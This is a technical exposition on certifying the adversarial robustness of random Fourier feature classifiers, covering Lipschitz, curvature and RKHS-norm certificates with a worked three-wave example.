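# Certified adversarial robustness of random Fourier feature classifiers

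## Random Fourier feature classifiers and what a robustness certificate states

A random Fourier feature classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes using a weighted sum of cosine waves. The waves have random directions and wavelengths, and training sets only their weights. Rahimi and Recht (2007) proposed the construction in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* as a faster substitute for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that learn complicated decision boundaries but become slow on large datasets. As with most classifiers, a small, deliberate change to an input can change its classification. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration below a stated size changes the classification of a given input.

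### From a kernel to random cosine waves

A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. It must be positive definite, meaning that $k(x,y)=\langle\phi(x),\phi(y)\rangle$ for some map $\phi$ into a possibly infinite-dimensional space. A shift-invariant kernel depends only on $x-y$, so moving both inputs by the same amount does not change its value. The standard example is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, whose bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance over which two inputs count as similar.

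A kernel machine is a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training points,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\,k(x,x_j).$$

Support vector machines, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression produce this form but minimise different losses. Functions of this kind, together with their limits, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. The RKHS norm of a kernel machine is given by $\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, and training usually penalises it. This norm matters for robustness because it limits how fast the score can vary. If $k(x,x)=1$, then $|f(x)-f(y)|\le\|f\|\sqrt{2-2k(x,y)}$ for any two inputs.

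A kernel machine uses the similarities between all pairs of training points. With $n$ training points, kernel ridge regression takes time proportional to $n^3$ and memory proportional to $n^2$, while a linear model on $s$ features takes time proportional to $ns^2$ and memory proportional to $ns$ (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*). The aim is therefore to find a small set of features whose inner product approximates the kernel.

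Bochner's theorem supplies it. A continuous shift-invariant function is positive definite exactly when it is a mixture of waves with non-negative weights. If the kernel equals 1 at zero distance, those weights form a probability distribution $p$ over frequencies $w$, and for a real-valued kernel

$$k(x-y)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[\cos(w\cdot(x-y))\big].$$

Sampling can estimate an expectation. Draw $m$ frequencies from $p$ and average the cosines. What remains is to separate $x$ from $y$, and a school identity does that: $\cos(w\cdot(x-y))=\cos(w\cdot x)\cos(w\cdot y)+\sin(w\cdot x)\sin(w\cdot y)$. In the paired form each frequency therefore contributes two features,

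$$z(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\big[\cos(w_1\cdot x),\ \sin(w_1\cdot x),\ \dots,\ \cos(w_m\cdot x),\ \sin(w_m\cdot x)\big],$$

and $z(x)\cdot z(y)$ is the average of the $m$ cosines.

The cosine-with-phase form needs only one feature per frequency, $\sqrt{2/m}\,\cos(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$, where the phase $b_i$ is drawn uniformly from $[0,2\pi]$. Multiplying the feature's values at $x$ and $y$ gives the wanted term $\cos(w_i\cdot(x-y))$ plus an unwanted term $\cos(w_i\cdot(x+y)+2b_i)$, which averages to zero over the random phase but not in any particular sample.

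That nuisance term adds variance. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (Sutherland and Schneider, 2015) showed that, for the Gaussian kernel and an equal number of features, the paired form never has higher variance, although it uses only half as many frequencies. At zero distance its error is zero, since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$. Yet the three software libraries Sutherland and Schneider knew of, including scikit-learn, all used phases. Of the first 100 papers that cited Rahimi and Recht, 28 used the features without specifying the form. Anyone who certifies a model built by somebody else should therefore check the code to see which form it uses.

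The kernel determines the distribution of the frequencies $w$. For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$, each coordinate of $w$ is normal with standard deviation $1/\sigma$, so a narrower kernel gives faster waves. For the Laplacian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|_1)$, the coordinates follow a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails occasionally produce an extremely fast wave. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, found that the measured robustness of Laplacian random feature classifiers varied considerably while that of Gaussian ones was stable, and they attributed this partly to the heavy tails.

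### The classifier as a network with one hidden layer

Fit a linear model on the features, fold all scale factors into its weights, and the result is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i\cos(w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

with the sign of $f$ as the predicted class. The formula covers the paired form too, because $A\cos t+B\sin t$ equals $\sqrt{A^2+B^2}\,\cos(t-\theta)$ for a suitable angle $\theta$. An intercept, if the training software adds one, is a wave of frequency zero.

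A random Fourier feature classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer. The layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ whose rows are the frequencies, adds the phases and applies the cosine. The output is a weighted sum of the resulting features. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) also describes random feature models as networks, but calls them two-layer because it counts the output as a layer. The first layer is random, and only the second is trained. With squared loss, the training is ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution.

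A random Fourier feature classifier is convenient to certify because it has a short explicit formula that is smooth everywhere and whose constants are all known. The difficulty is that the formula uses cosines, which oscillate forever, while exact verification tools for neural networks are mostly built for the ReLU function $\max(0,t)$, which consists of two straight pieces. Every exact method in the taxonomy of *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, is for ReLU networks.

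The sampled model is the finite classifier obtained by drawing the frequencies and fixing them. It is a different function from the kernel machine it approximates, though their test errors are sometimes close. In Rahimi and Recht's experiments on the Adult census data, a sampled model with 500 frequencies had 14.9% test error after 9 seconds of training, while an exact support vector machine had 15.1% after 7 minutes. On the Forest Cover data, a sampled model with 5,000 frequencies had 11.6% test error, compared with 2.2% for the exact machine. Part of that gap may come from the loss, since they trained the sampled model with least squares. Even at equal error rates, the two functions differ at individual inputs, so a proof about the kernel machine does not apply to the sampled model without a bound on the difference.

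### Certified radius, soundness and completeness

The margin is the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. With two classes and a single score, it is $|f(x)|$. With more classes that share the same features, the difference between any two class scores is a weighted sum of the same cosines, so the two-class analysis applies to the predicted class paired with each of the other classes in turn.

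The perturbation set contains all inputs that the adversary may substitute for the original. Here it is a ball of given radius around the input, and the choice of norm is part of what is certified. A Euclidean ball limits the total length of the change, whereas a maximum-norm ball lets every coordinate change by up to $\varepsilon$. For an image of 784 pixels, the smallest Euclidean ball containing a maximum-norm ball of radius $8/255$, a common benchmark value, has radius $28\times 8/255\approx 0.88$. Two certificates for such images with the same radius but different norms can therefore differ in strength by a factor of 28.

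Li and colleagues write verification as a minimisation. For two classes and a positive score at $x_0$, the decision is stable within radius $r$ if

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|\le r} f(x)>0.$$

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) reverse this question in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* and look for the smallest change that alters the decision. Neither problem is convex in general, so finding the exact answer tends to be intractable, and one can usually compute only a bound. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision at one input. The certificate remains valid if inputs must also stay in a permitted range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, because the adversary has fewer options.

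A small example will serve for the methods that follow. Take the three frequencies $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(3,4)$, the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and no phases:

$$f(x)=\cos(x_1)+0.5\cos(2x_2)+0.1\cos(3x_1+4x_2).$$

At the input $(0.5,0)$ the terms are 0.878, 0.5 and 0.007, so the score is about 1.385 and the predicted class is positive. A grid search over the plane, refined near the zero line, finds the nearest sign change at about $(1.40, 0.94)$, a Euclidean distance of 1.305 away. Another sign change, in a very different direction, is almost as close, at about $(1.64,-0.64)$, 1.310 away. It is fine to describe the true distance as "about 1.31", but a certified radius of 1.31 would be false because the sign already changes at 1.305. This is why certified radii are rounded down.

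The grid search is feasible here because the input has only two coordinates. With 100 grid points per axis, it takes 10,000 evaluations, while a 784-pixel image would take $10^{1568}$.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unstable input, and complete if it certifies every stable one. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, since a program that never certifies is sound and one that always certifies is complete. In the example, a method that returns 0.8 is sound but loose, one that returns 1.30 is sound and nearly exact, and one that returns 1.35 is unsound. Names for the errors vary across the literature. *SoK* treats certification as the positive outcome, so it calls an uncertified stable input a false negative. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey from the formal verification field, treats the same error as a false alarm and so calls it a false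 positive.

Complete verification is computationally demanding, and for ReLU networks it is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note. Most practical certifiers are therefore sound but not complete. They compute a lower bound on the minimum above and decline to certify the input when the bound is not positive. A refusal can result from either an unstable input or a loose bound, and the verifier's output does not show which.

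Soundness is also limited because the proof assumes real arithmetic, while the deployed model runs in floating point. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built neural networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier they tested. They were designed to deceive, so the result does not show that ordinary models often fail this way. Still, a certificate that rests on a lower bound of $10^{-7}$ deserves little trust unless the certifier has accounted for rounding error, including the error of the cosine routine.

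Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the verifier proves stable at a given radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported a certified accuracy of 49% at Euclidean radius 0.5 for an ImageNet classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. The paper notes that a change of Euclidean size 1.0 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

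### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

An attack searches for an adversarial example. Finding one altered input that changes the decision disproves stability at that radius, but a failed attack shows only that the points it tried did not change the decision. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

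In the running example, the simplest attack computes the direction in which the score falls fastest at $(0.5,0)$ and moves that way in a straight line. The score reaches zero after a distance of about 1.39, so the attack fails if the adversary's budget is 1.35. A test report would then list the input as robust at 1.35, even though the score changes sign at 1.305 in a direction the attack didn't check. An attack that recomputes its direction at every step does better, but it can still stop at the near-tie at 1.310. With thousands of waves instead of three, there may be many such places.

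Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many heuristic defences that had looked robust when first published. Tests of such defences usually measure empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under particular attacks. This share is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

Yadav and colleagues report that robustness rises with the number of random features in nearly all their set-ups, and that kernel machines beat ordinarily trained neural networks by up to 40 percentage points in some multiclass tasks. They correctly define robust accuracy as the probability that no harmful perturbation exists, and estimate it by searching for one with AutoPGD, a strong gradient-based attack. They also ran a gradient-free attack to check that misleading gradients were not making the models look more robust than they were. The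 testing was careful, and the differences between model families may well be real, but the results do not establish a certified radius.

### Three kinds of chance

Guarantees for these models often hold "with high probability", where the randomness can come from sampling the frequencies, a certifier's noise, or the test data.

Rahimi and Recht proved that random Fourier features closely approximate the kernel for all but a small fraction of random draws of the frequencies. Such theorems are useful before training, for choosing the number of features. After training, the frequencies are fixed and known. If 99% of draws would give a model with some desired radius, the trained model could still be among the other 1%.

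Some certifiers use randomly sampled noise. The method of Cohen and colleagues averages a model's decisions over Gaussian noise added to the input. Their experiments used 100,000 noise samples per input and allowed each certificate a 0.1% chance of failure. Over a test set of 10,000 inputs, the guarantee therefore allows an average of up to ten false certificates, without indicating which ones are false.

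Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so their 49% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points as an estimate for the whole population of images. This uncertainty does not affect the certificate for any individual image. Some theoretical work covers only the population average. Hassani and Javanmard, for instance, derive the expected error under attack in the limit where the numbers of features, training points and input coordinates all grow in proportion. Their result does not give a radius for any individual input.

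A certificate for the sampled model does not need any of the three. Once $W$, the phases and the weights are fixed, $f$ is an explicit function that either stays positive on a ball around $x_0$ or does not, so a proof that it does is deterministic. The proof holds even against an adversary who knows all the model's parameters, as work on certification normally assumes, so the random frequencies need not be kept secret. However, it applies only to that draw of frequencies. Retraining with a new random seed produces new frequencies, and whoever publishes the certificates must then compute all of them again.

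## Certificates from bounds on slope and curvature

The cheapest certificate needs two numbers: the score at the input and a limit on how steeply the score can fall. If a score of 1.4 can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays positive for a distance of 0.7. In general, if $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$, then $f(x)\ge f(x_0)-L\|x-x_0\|$, and a positive score at $x_0$ stays positive within any distance smaller than

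$$r=\frac{f(x_0)}{L}.$$

For a negative score, the certificate uses $|f(x_0)|$ instead of $f(x_0)$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks with known Lipschitz constants, that certification takes little computation. Because $L$ is the same for every input, each certificate requires only one evaluation of the model.

With several classes, their theorem divides the margin by $2^{1/q}L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of class scores in the $p$-norm and $1/p+1/q=1$. The divisor is $\sqrt2L$ for Euclidean perturbations and $2L$ for the maximum norm. Random feature models allow a better certificate, because one can bound the slope of each difference between two class scores directly, divide each difference by its bound, and keep the smallest ratio.

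### Three bounds on the slope

The gradient of the sampled model is

$$\nabla f(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i\sin(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,w_i,$$

and its greatest length over all $x$ is the global Lipschitz constant. Every sine lies between $-1$ and $1$. It is therefore enough to bound the length of $\sum_i s_ia_iw_i$ over all numbers $s_i$ in that range, and there are three easy ways to do it.

The triangle inequality bounds the gradient's norm by $\sum_i|a_i|\|w_i\|$. A second bound comes from writing the gradient as the matrix $W^\top$ applied to the vector with entries $s_ia_i$. That vector is no longer than the weight vector $a$, and $W^\top$ stretches any vector by at most the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest singular value of $W$, so the bound is $\|a\|\|W\|$. This is the usual product of layer constants for neural networks, which Brau and colleagues describe as overly pessimistic. A third bound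 comes from multiplying each row $w_i$ by $a_i$, so that the matrix is applied to the vector of the $s_i$ instead. That vector's length is at most $\sqrt D$, so the bound is $\sqrt D$ times the spectral norm of the rescaled matrix.

The running example has frequencies $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(3,4)$, weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and a score of 1.3846 at the input $(0.5,0)$. The nearest sign change is 1.305 away.

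| Slope bound | Value in the example | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum_i \lvert a_i\rvert\,\lVert w_i\rVert$ | 2.5 | 0.553 |
| $\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert$ | 5.940 | 0.233 |
| $\sqrt D\,\lVert \mathrm{diag}(a)W\rVert$ | 1.937 | 0.715 |

The exact Lipschitz constant of this model is $\sqrt{1.3^2+1.4^2}\approx1.911$. The gradient reaches this length at $(\pi/2,\pi/4)$, where all three sines equal 1, and no other choice of the $s_i$ makes it longer. Even the best possible global slope bound would therefore certify a radius of only 0.724. The steepest point determines this bound but does not affect the true radius, because it is 1.328 away from the input, further than the nearest sign change.

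Larger models have the same problem. Frequencies drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely have no integer relations. By Kronecker's theorem, the sines then come arbitrarily close to any pattern of signs at some input, usually very far from the data. The exact global constant is therefore the maximum over all $2^D$ sign patterns.

Which of the three bounds is smallest depends on the weights and the frequencies. The term-by-term sum is best when only a few weights are non-zero, or when the input has a single coordinate. It is poor when many waves point in different directions, because it adds their maximum slopes as if they all pointed in the same direction. For Gaussian frequencies, 784 input coordinates, 5,000 waves and weights of equal size, it is about 20 times as large as $\|a\|\|W\|$.

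The other two bounds coincide when all weights have the same size. Scaling the rows helps if the fast waves have small weights, as in the example, where the fastest wave has weight 0.1. If a few weights dominate, $\|a\|\|W\|$ can be smaller, since the factor $\sqrt D$ in the row-scaled bound grows with the number of waves, however small their weights. All three bounds are valid, so one can compute them all and use the smallest.

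In fact they belong to one family. For any positive numbers $t_i$,

$$L\le\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i t_i}\;\big\|\mathrm{diag}(a_i/\sqrt{t_i})\,W\big\|.$$

Setting $t_i=a_i^2$ gives the second row of the table, and $t_i=1$ gives the third. Setting $t_i=|a_i|\|w_i\|$ gives a value that never exceeds the one in the first row. In the example, $t=(1,1,0.7)$ raises the radius to 0.723, almost the largest that a global constant can give. Finding the best $t$ is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem over matrices. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that such programs give accurate Lipschitz bounds for neural networks but scale badly. With thousands of waves, trying a few choices of $t$ is more realistic.

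For perturbations in the maximum norm, the term-by-term sum replaces the Euclidean length of $w_i$ with its dual norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the example, the term-by-term sum is $1+1+0.7=2.7$, which gives a radius of 0.512. Dividing the Euclidean radius of 0.715 by $\sqrt d=\sqrt2$ is also valid and gives a slightly smaller radius of 0.505. For image-sized models with Gaussian frequencies, converting the Euclidean radius this way gives a much larger radius than the term-by-term sum.

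Software often estimates a spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the slope bound is too small and the certificate may be false. For 784 coordinates it is safer to form the $784\times784$ matrix $W^\top W$, compute all its eigenvalues and add a margin for rounding error.

Using the input itself improves the bound with little extra computation. A certificate only compares $x_0$ with other points, so Entesari and colleagues define an anchored Lipschitz constant, which fixes one of the two points at the input. A cosine that starts at its crest falls by at most 0.725 per radian on average, because it is flat at the top. In the example, the second wave is exactly at its crest and the first is near it. The anchored constants of the three waves are about 0.865, 0.725 and 1, which reduces the term-by-term sum from 2.5 to 2.09 and raises the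 certified radius from that sum from 0.553 to 0.663.

### Using the gradient at the input

The gradient at $x_0$ is known exactly, and it is usually much shorter than the global bound. What is missing is a limit on how quickly it can change. Suppose the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has spectral norm at most $M$ everywhere. Writing $g$ for the gradient at $x_0$, Taylor's theorem gives

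$$f(x_0+\delta)\ge f(x_0)-\|g\|\|\delta\|-\tfrac{M}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

The right side is positive until $\|\delta\|$ reaches

$$r=\frac{-\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+2Mf(x_0)}}{M}.$$

Entesari and colleagues derived this closed form, also for other norms. The use of curvature for certificates goes back to Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, who also showed how to obtain $M$ for any network with one hidden layer whose activation function has a bounded second derivative. Most ReLU tools are useless for cosines, but this theorem fits them perfectly, since the second derivative of a cosine lies between $-1$ and $1$. The Hessian of the sampled model is $-\sum_ia_i\cos(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\,w_iw_i^\top$, so $M$ can be the largest eigenvalue of

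$$\sum_i|a_i|\,w_iw_i^\top=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(|a|)\,W.$$

In the example, this matrix has rows $(1.9,1.2)$ and $(1.2,3.6)$, and $M\approx4.221$. The gradient at the input is $(-0.779,-0.399)$, with length 0.875. The certified radius is 0.628, which is larger than the radius from the plain term-by-term bound and smaller than the radius from the row-scaled bound.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020), a control theory paper that fits random Fourier features to functions marking a machine's safe states, uses a simpler bound on the Hessian, the largest weight times $\|W\|^2$. Here that bound gives $M=28$ and a radius of only 0.284, so the weighted matrix is worth the small extra effort. The paper's planar experiment, with 200 random features, obtained local Lipschitz constants from the gradient lengths at sample points. A certificate based on those lengths should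 add $M$ times the distance from the sample point, because the gradient at one point does not limit the slope nearby.

Entesari and colleagues give a condition under which curvature beats slope. Rearranged for a single score, it is

$$f(x_0)\le\frac{2L(L-\|g\|)}{M}.$$

The condition holds easily near the decision boundary, where the score is small and the second-order radius approaches $f(x_0)/\|g\|$, which would be the distance to the boundary if $f$ were linear. When all weights have equal size, $L^2/M$ equals $\sum_i|a_i|$, the highest score the model could reach, so the second-order certificate gives the larger radius at every input whose gradient is at most half as long as the global bound. With 784 coordinates, 5,000 Gaussian waves and random signs in the sum, the gradient's length would be about a fifth of the bound. Trained weights do not have random signs, so this estimate is a reason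 to try the second-order certificate on a real model but does not predict how well it will do.

There is no need to choose between the two. At distance $t$ from the input the slope is at most $\|g\|+Mt$, and it is also at most $L$. Taking the smaller limit at every distance gives

$$r=\frac{f(x_0)}{L}+\frac{(L-\|g\|)^2}{2ML},$$

provided the second-order radius is larger than $(L-\|g\|)/M$, the distance at which the two limits cross. Otherwise the second-order radius stands. In the example the limits cross at about 0.25, and the combined radius is 0.783. It uses only numbers that the two separate certificates already need.

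Singla and Feizi's own certificate certifies a larger radius with the same $M$, but it requires solving an optimisation problem for every input. They minimise $\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2+\eta f(x)$ over $x$. For a positive score and any $\eta$ between 0 and $1/M$, this problem is convex, and its minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the decision boundary. In the example, the best $\eta$ is $1/M$, which gives a radius of 0.778 instead of 0.628.

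If the minimiser lies exactly on the decision boundary, the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary rather than just bounding it. Singla and Feizi report that this happened for 44.17% of MNIST digits for a network with one hidden layer and 19.53% for a network with three. In the example, the minimiser is near $(0.694,0.106)$, where the score is still about 1.18, so it is not on the boundary.

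### How the number of frequencies affects the bound

The norm of $W$ grows as one adds frequencies, while the weights usually shrink, so the formulas above do not show directly how $D$ affects the certificate. It is clearer to write the score as $f(x)=v\cdot z(x)$, where $z$ is the paired feature map with $D$ frequencies and $v$ holds the weights before any scale factors are folded in. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of first derivatives of $z$. Each frequency contributes one sine row and one cosine row, and therefore

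$$J(x)^\top J(x)=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\sin^2(w_i\cdot x)+\cos^2(w_i\cdot x)\big)w_iw_i^\top=\frac{W^\top W}{D}.$$

The paired map stretches space by the same amounts at every input, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly $\|W\|/\sqrt D$. The score's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $\|v\|\,\|W\|/\sqrt D$.

For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$, $W^\top W/D$ is an estimate of the frequencies' covariance matrix, which is the identity divided by $\sigma^2$. With unlimited frequencies, the Lipschitz constant would be $1/\sigma$. With finitely many, sampling error makes some directions steeper than others, and the steepest one determines the constant. A standard result on random matrices gives approximately

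$$\frac{\|W\|}{\sqrt D}\approx\frac1\sigma\Big(1+\sqrt{d/D}\Big).$$

For images of 784 pixels, the factor is about 1.40 with 5,000 frequencies and 1.20 with 20,000. Getting within 5% of the limit takes 400 frequencies per input coordinate, or about 314,000 in total. A model can approximate the kernel well enough for accurate classification with far fewer, so someone who chooses $D$ by test accuracy alone may lose much of the certified radius.

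*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* adds the term $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/D}$ to the bracket to obtain an upper bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A follow-up, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), repeats the formula. For a finished model, it is better to compute $\|W\|$ directly, because the guarantee is then no longer probabilistic. Both papers use $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the frequencies, so their $\sigma$ is the reciprocal of the bandwidth used here.

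Both papers use the cosine-with-phase form, whose Lipschitz constant is larger. Its derivative has only the sine rows, scaled by $\sqrt2$, and the sines can all be close to $\pm1$ at once. By the same argument from Kronecker's theorem as above, its Lipschitz constant over the whole input space is $\sqrt2\,\|W\|/\sqrt D$. The paired form has a smaller constant even when both forms have the same number of features, so that the paired form has half as many frequencies. With 5,000 features and 784 coordinates, the constant is about $1.56/\sigma$ for the paired form and $1.97/\sigma$ for the form with phases.

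The slope certificate for paired features also has a maximum radius. The vector $z(x)$ always has length 1, so the score cannot exceed $\|v\|$ and the radius cannot exceed $\sqrt D/\|W\|$, which is about 0.72 bandwidths with 5,000 frequencies and 0.83 with 20,000. An intercept raises this limit because it adds to the score without adding slope.

### The RKHS norm and the exact Gaussian kernel

The exact kernel machine has a similar certificate, which follows from the RKHS-norm inequality $|f(x)-f(y)|\le\|f\|\sqrt{2-2k(x,y)}$. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, calls this result folklore and states that the RKHS norm of $f$ is a Lipschitz constant for $f$ when the distance between inputs is the kernel distance $\sqrt{2-2k(x,y)}$ instead of the Euclidean distance.

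To get a radius in ordinary units, put the Gaussian kernel into the inequality and solve for the distance at which the allowed change equals the score. With $m=|f(x_0)|/\|f\|$,

$$r=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln(1-m^2/2)}.$$

For small $m$, this radius is close to $\sigma m$. Without a bias term, $|f(x)|\le\|f\|$ at every input, so $m$ cannot exceed 1 and the radius cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln2}$, or about 1.18 bandwidths.

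That limit comes from the inequality, not the classifier. The ratio $m$ equals 1 only if $f$ is a multiple of $k(x_0,\cdot)$, a Gaussian bump centred at the input. Such a bump never changes sign, so its true radius is infinite.

An argument with angles removes the limit. The score $f(x)$ is the inner product of $f$ with the unit vector $k(x,\cdot)$, and it is positive as long as the angle between them is below 90 degrees. At $x_0$ the cosine of this angle is $m$. Moving to $x$ turns the unit vector by an angle whose cosine is $k(x_0,x)$. The sign therefore cannot change while the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, which for the Gaussian kernel means

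$$r=\sigma\sqrt{-\ln(1-m^2)}.$$

At $m=0.9$ this certifies 1.28 bandwidths instead of 1.01. No proof that uses only $m$ and the kernel can certify a larger distance, because for every $m$ below 1 some function in the space changes sign at exactly the certified distance.

The angle argument also applies to the sampled model. The paired feature vector moves on a unit sphere at a rate of at most $\|W\|/\sqrt D$, so the certified radius is $(\sqrt D/\|W\|)\arcsin(|f(x_0)|/\|v\|)$. In the running example, this radius is 0.259, compared with 0.233 from the product bound.

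These refinements matter little for large kernel machines, where $m$ is usually small. For example, with 10,000 training points that are far apart compared with the bandwidth and have coefficients of $\pm1$, the squared norm is about 10,000 and the score at a training point is about 1. Then $m$ is 0.01, and both formulas give a radius of about 0.01 bandwidths. The true radius is far larger, because the classifier is practically a single bump near that training point, while the norm includes contributions from all training points, even those with no influence at $x_0$.

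*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tests the RKHS-norm bound on the slope on 100 random Gaussian kernel classifiers, each with 100 MNIST digits as centres and the median distance between points as bandwidth, and reports that the bound can be loose. Some of the gap may come from the paper's use of the factor $\max(1/\sigma,1)$ in the Gaussian bound, which is larger than the correct factor, $1/\sigma$, whenever the bandwidth $\sigma$ exceeds 1. Bounds computed only over the neighbourhood of the input avoid much of this looseness and belong with the other methods for exact kernel classifiers.

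van Waarde and Sepulchre (2021), in *Training Lipschitz continuous operators using reproducing kernels*, give the RKHS norm in closed form for kernel ridge regression: $\|f\|=\|G^{1/2}(G+\gamma I)^{-1}y\|$, where $G$ is the matrix of kernel values between training points, $y$ the vector of labels and $\gamma$ the regularisation strength. They call a kernel nonexpansive if its feature map has Lipschitz constant at most 1, in which case the RKHS norm is a Lipschitz constant of the classifier. The Gaussian kernel, which they write as $\exp(-\|u-v\|^2/\sigma^2)$, is nonexpansive when $\sigma\ge\sqrt2$, or a bandwidth of at least 1 in the convention used here.

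### A closed form for other kernels

For kernels other than the Gaussian one needs the Lipschitz constant of the feature map $x\mapsto k(x,\cdot)$, which multiplies the RKHS norm. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, derived it exactly for a large family. An integral kernel is an average of products of features,

$$k(x,x')=\int\phi(\omega,x)\,\phi(\omega,x')\,dP(\omega),$$

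where $P$ is a probability distribution over the feature's parameters $\omega$. Every kernel that random features approximate has this form.

The theorem assumes that the inputs form an open convex set and that, for almost every $\omega$, the feature has a Lipschitz constant $F(\omega)$ with a finite mean square. At each input, almost every feature must also be differentiable, with measurable derivatives. The Lipschitz constant of the feature map is then the root mean square slope of the features, maximized over all inputs and directions. Earlier bounds typically assumed one Lipschitz constant for all features, but random cosines with Gaussian frequencies have no such constant because the frequencies can be arbitrarily large.

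For a continuous shift-invariant kernel with $k(x,x)=1$, the formula becomes

$$\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}\big(\mathbb{E}[ww^\top]\big)},$$

the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the frequencies' second-moment matrix. This is what $\|W\|/\sqrt D$ turns into when averages over sampled frequencies become expectations. Earlier work had already shown that this value is a valid bound if the mean squared frequency is finite. Reverdi and colleagues proved that it is the smallest possible one, and that with an infinite mean square the feature map is not Lipschitz at all.

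For the Gaussian kernel, the bound is the familiar $1/\sigma$. A cruder bound in the same paper assumes every cosine is at its steepest and uses the mean squared length of $w$ instead of the largest eigenvalue. For the same kernel it equals $\sqrt{2d}/\sigma$, which is about 40 times as large for 784 pixels.

For isotropic Matérn kernels with smoothness parameter $\nu$ and unit length scale, the constant is $\sqrt{\nu/(\nu-1)}$ when $\nu>1$, which gives 1.73 for $\nu=3/2$ and 1.29 for $\nu=5/2$. It is infinite when $\nu\le1$. For infinitely wide random ReLU networks whose weights have standard deviation $\gamma$, the constant is $\gamma/\sqrt2$, while the usual layer-by-layer bound gives $\gamma$.

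These constants are for the kernel machine, and Reverdi and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz constant of a finite random feature map converges to the kernel's constant as the number of features grows. They drew 3,000 random feature maps for each number of features, with one-dimensional inputs between $-1$ and $1$, and measured the slope at 99 grid points. The 90% quantile of the excess over the kernel's constant shrank towards zero for Gaussian, Matérn and ReLU features. This is encouraging, but one-dimensional inputs are the easiest case because the term $\sqrt{d/D}$ is then tiny.

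For paired Fourier features, the Lipschitz constant of the feature map converges to the kernel's as $D$ grows. The constant is exactly $\|W\|/\sqrt D$ and, for a fixed input dimension, $W^\top W/D$ converges to $\mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$ by the law of large numbers. For cosines with phases, the limit depends on the set of inputs. Over the whole space, the constant converges to $\sqrt2$ times the kernel's, because for every $D$ the sines in the gradient all come arbitrarily close to $\pm1$ at the same input. A bounded set may contain no such inputs, so this argument does not settle whether the constant converges to the kernel's there.

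### The Laplacian kernel

The Laplacian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|_1)$ is the hard case because its feature map has no Lipschitz constant. Its frequencies follow a Cauchy distribution, so they have no finite second moment, which a Lipschitz constant would require. This corresponds to the kernel's sharp peak at zero distance, where the Gaussian kernel is rounded.

Fiedler shows that if a kernel is Lipschitz, the functions in its RKHS still change by at most a constant times the square root of the distance. For the Laplacian kernel, the bound at $\ell_1$ distance $t$ is $\|f\|\sqrt{2-2e^{-t}}$, or about $\|f\|\sqrt{2t}$ near zero. This still allows a certificate, but a small one. The angle argument gives a radius of $r=-\tfrac12\ln(1-m^2)$, or about $m^2/2$, compared with about $m$ bandwidths for the Gaussian kernel. With $m=0.01$, as in the example of 10,000 separated points, the radius drops from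 0.01 to 0.00005.

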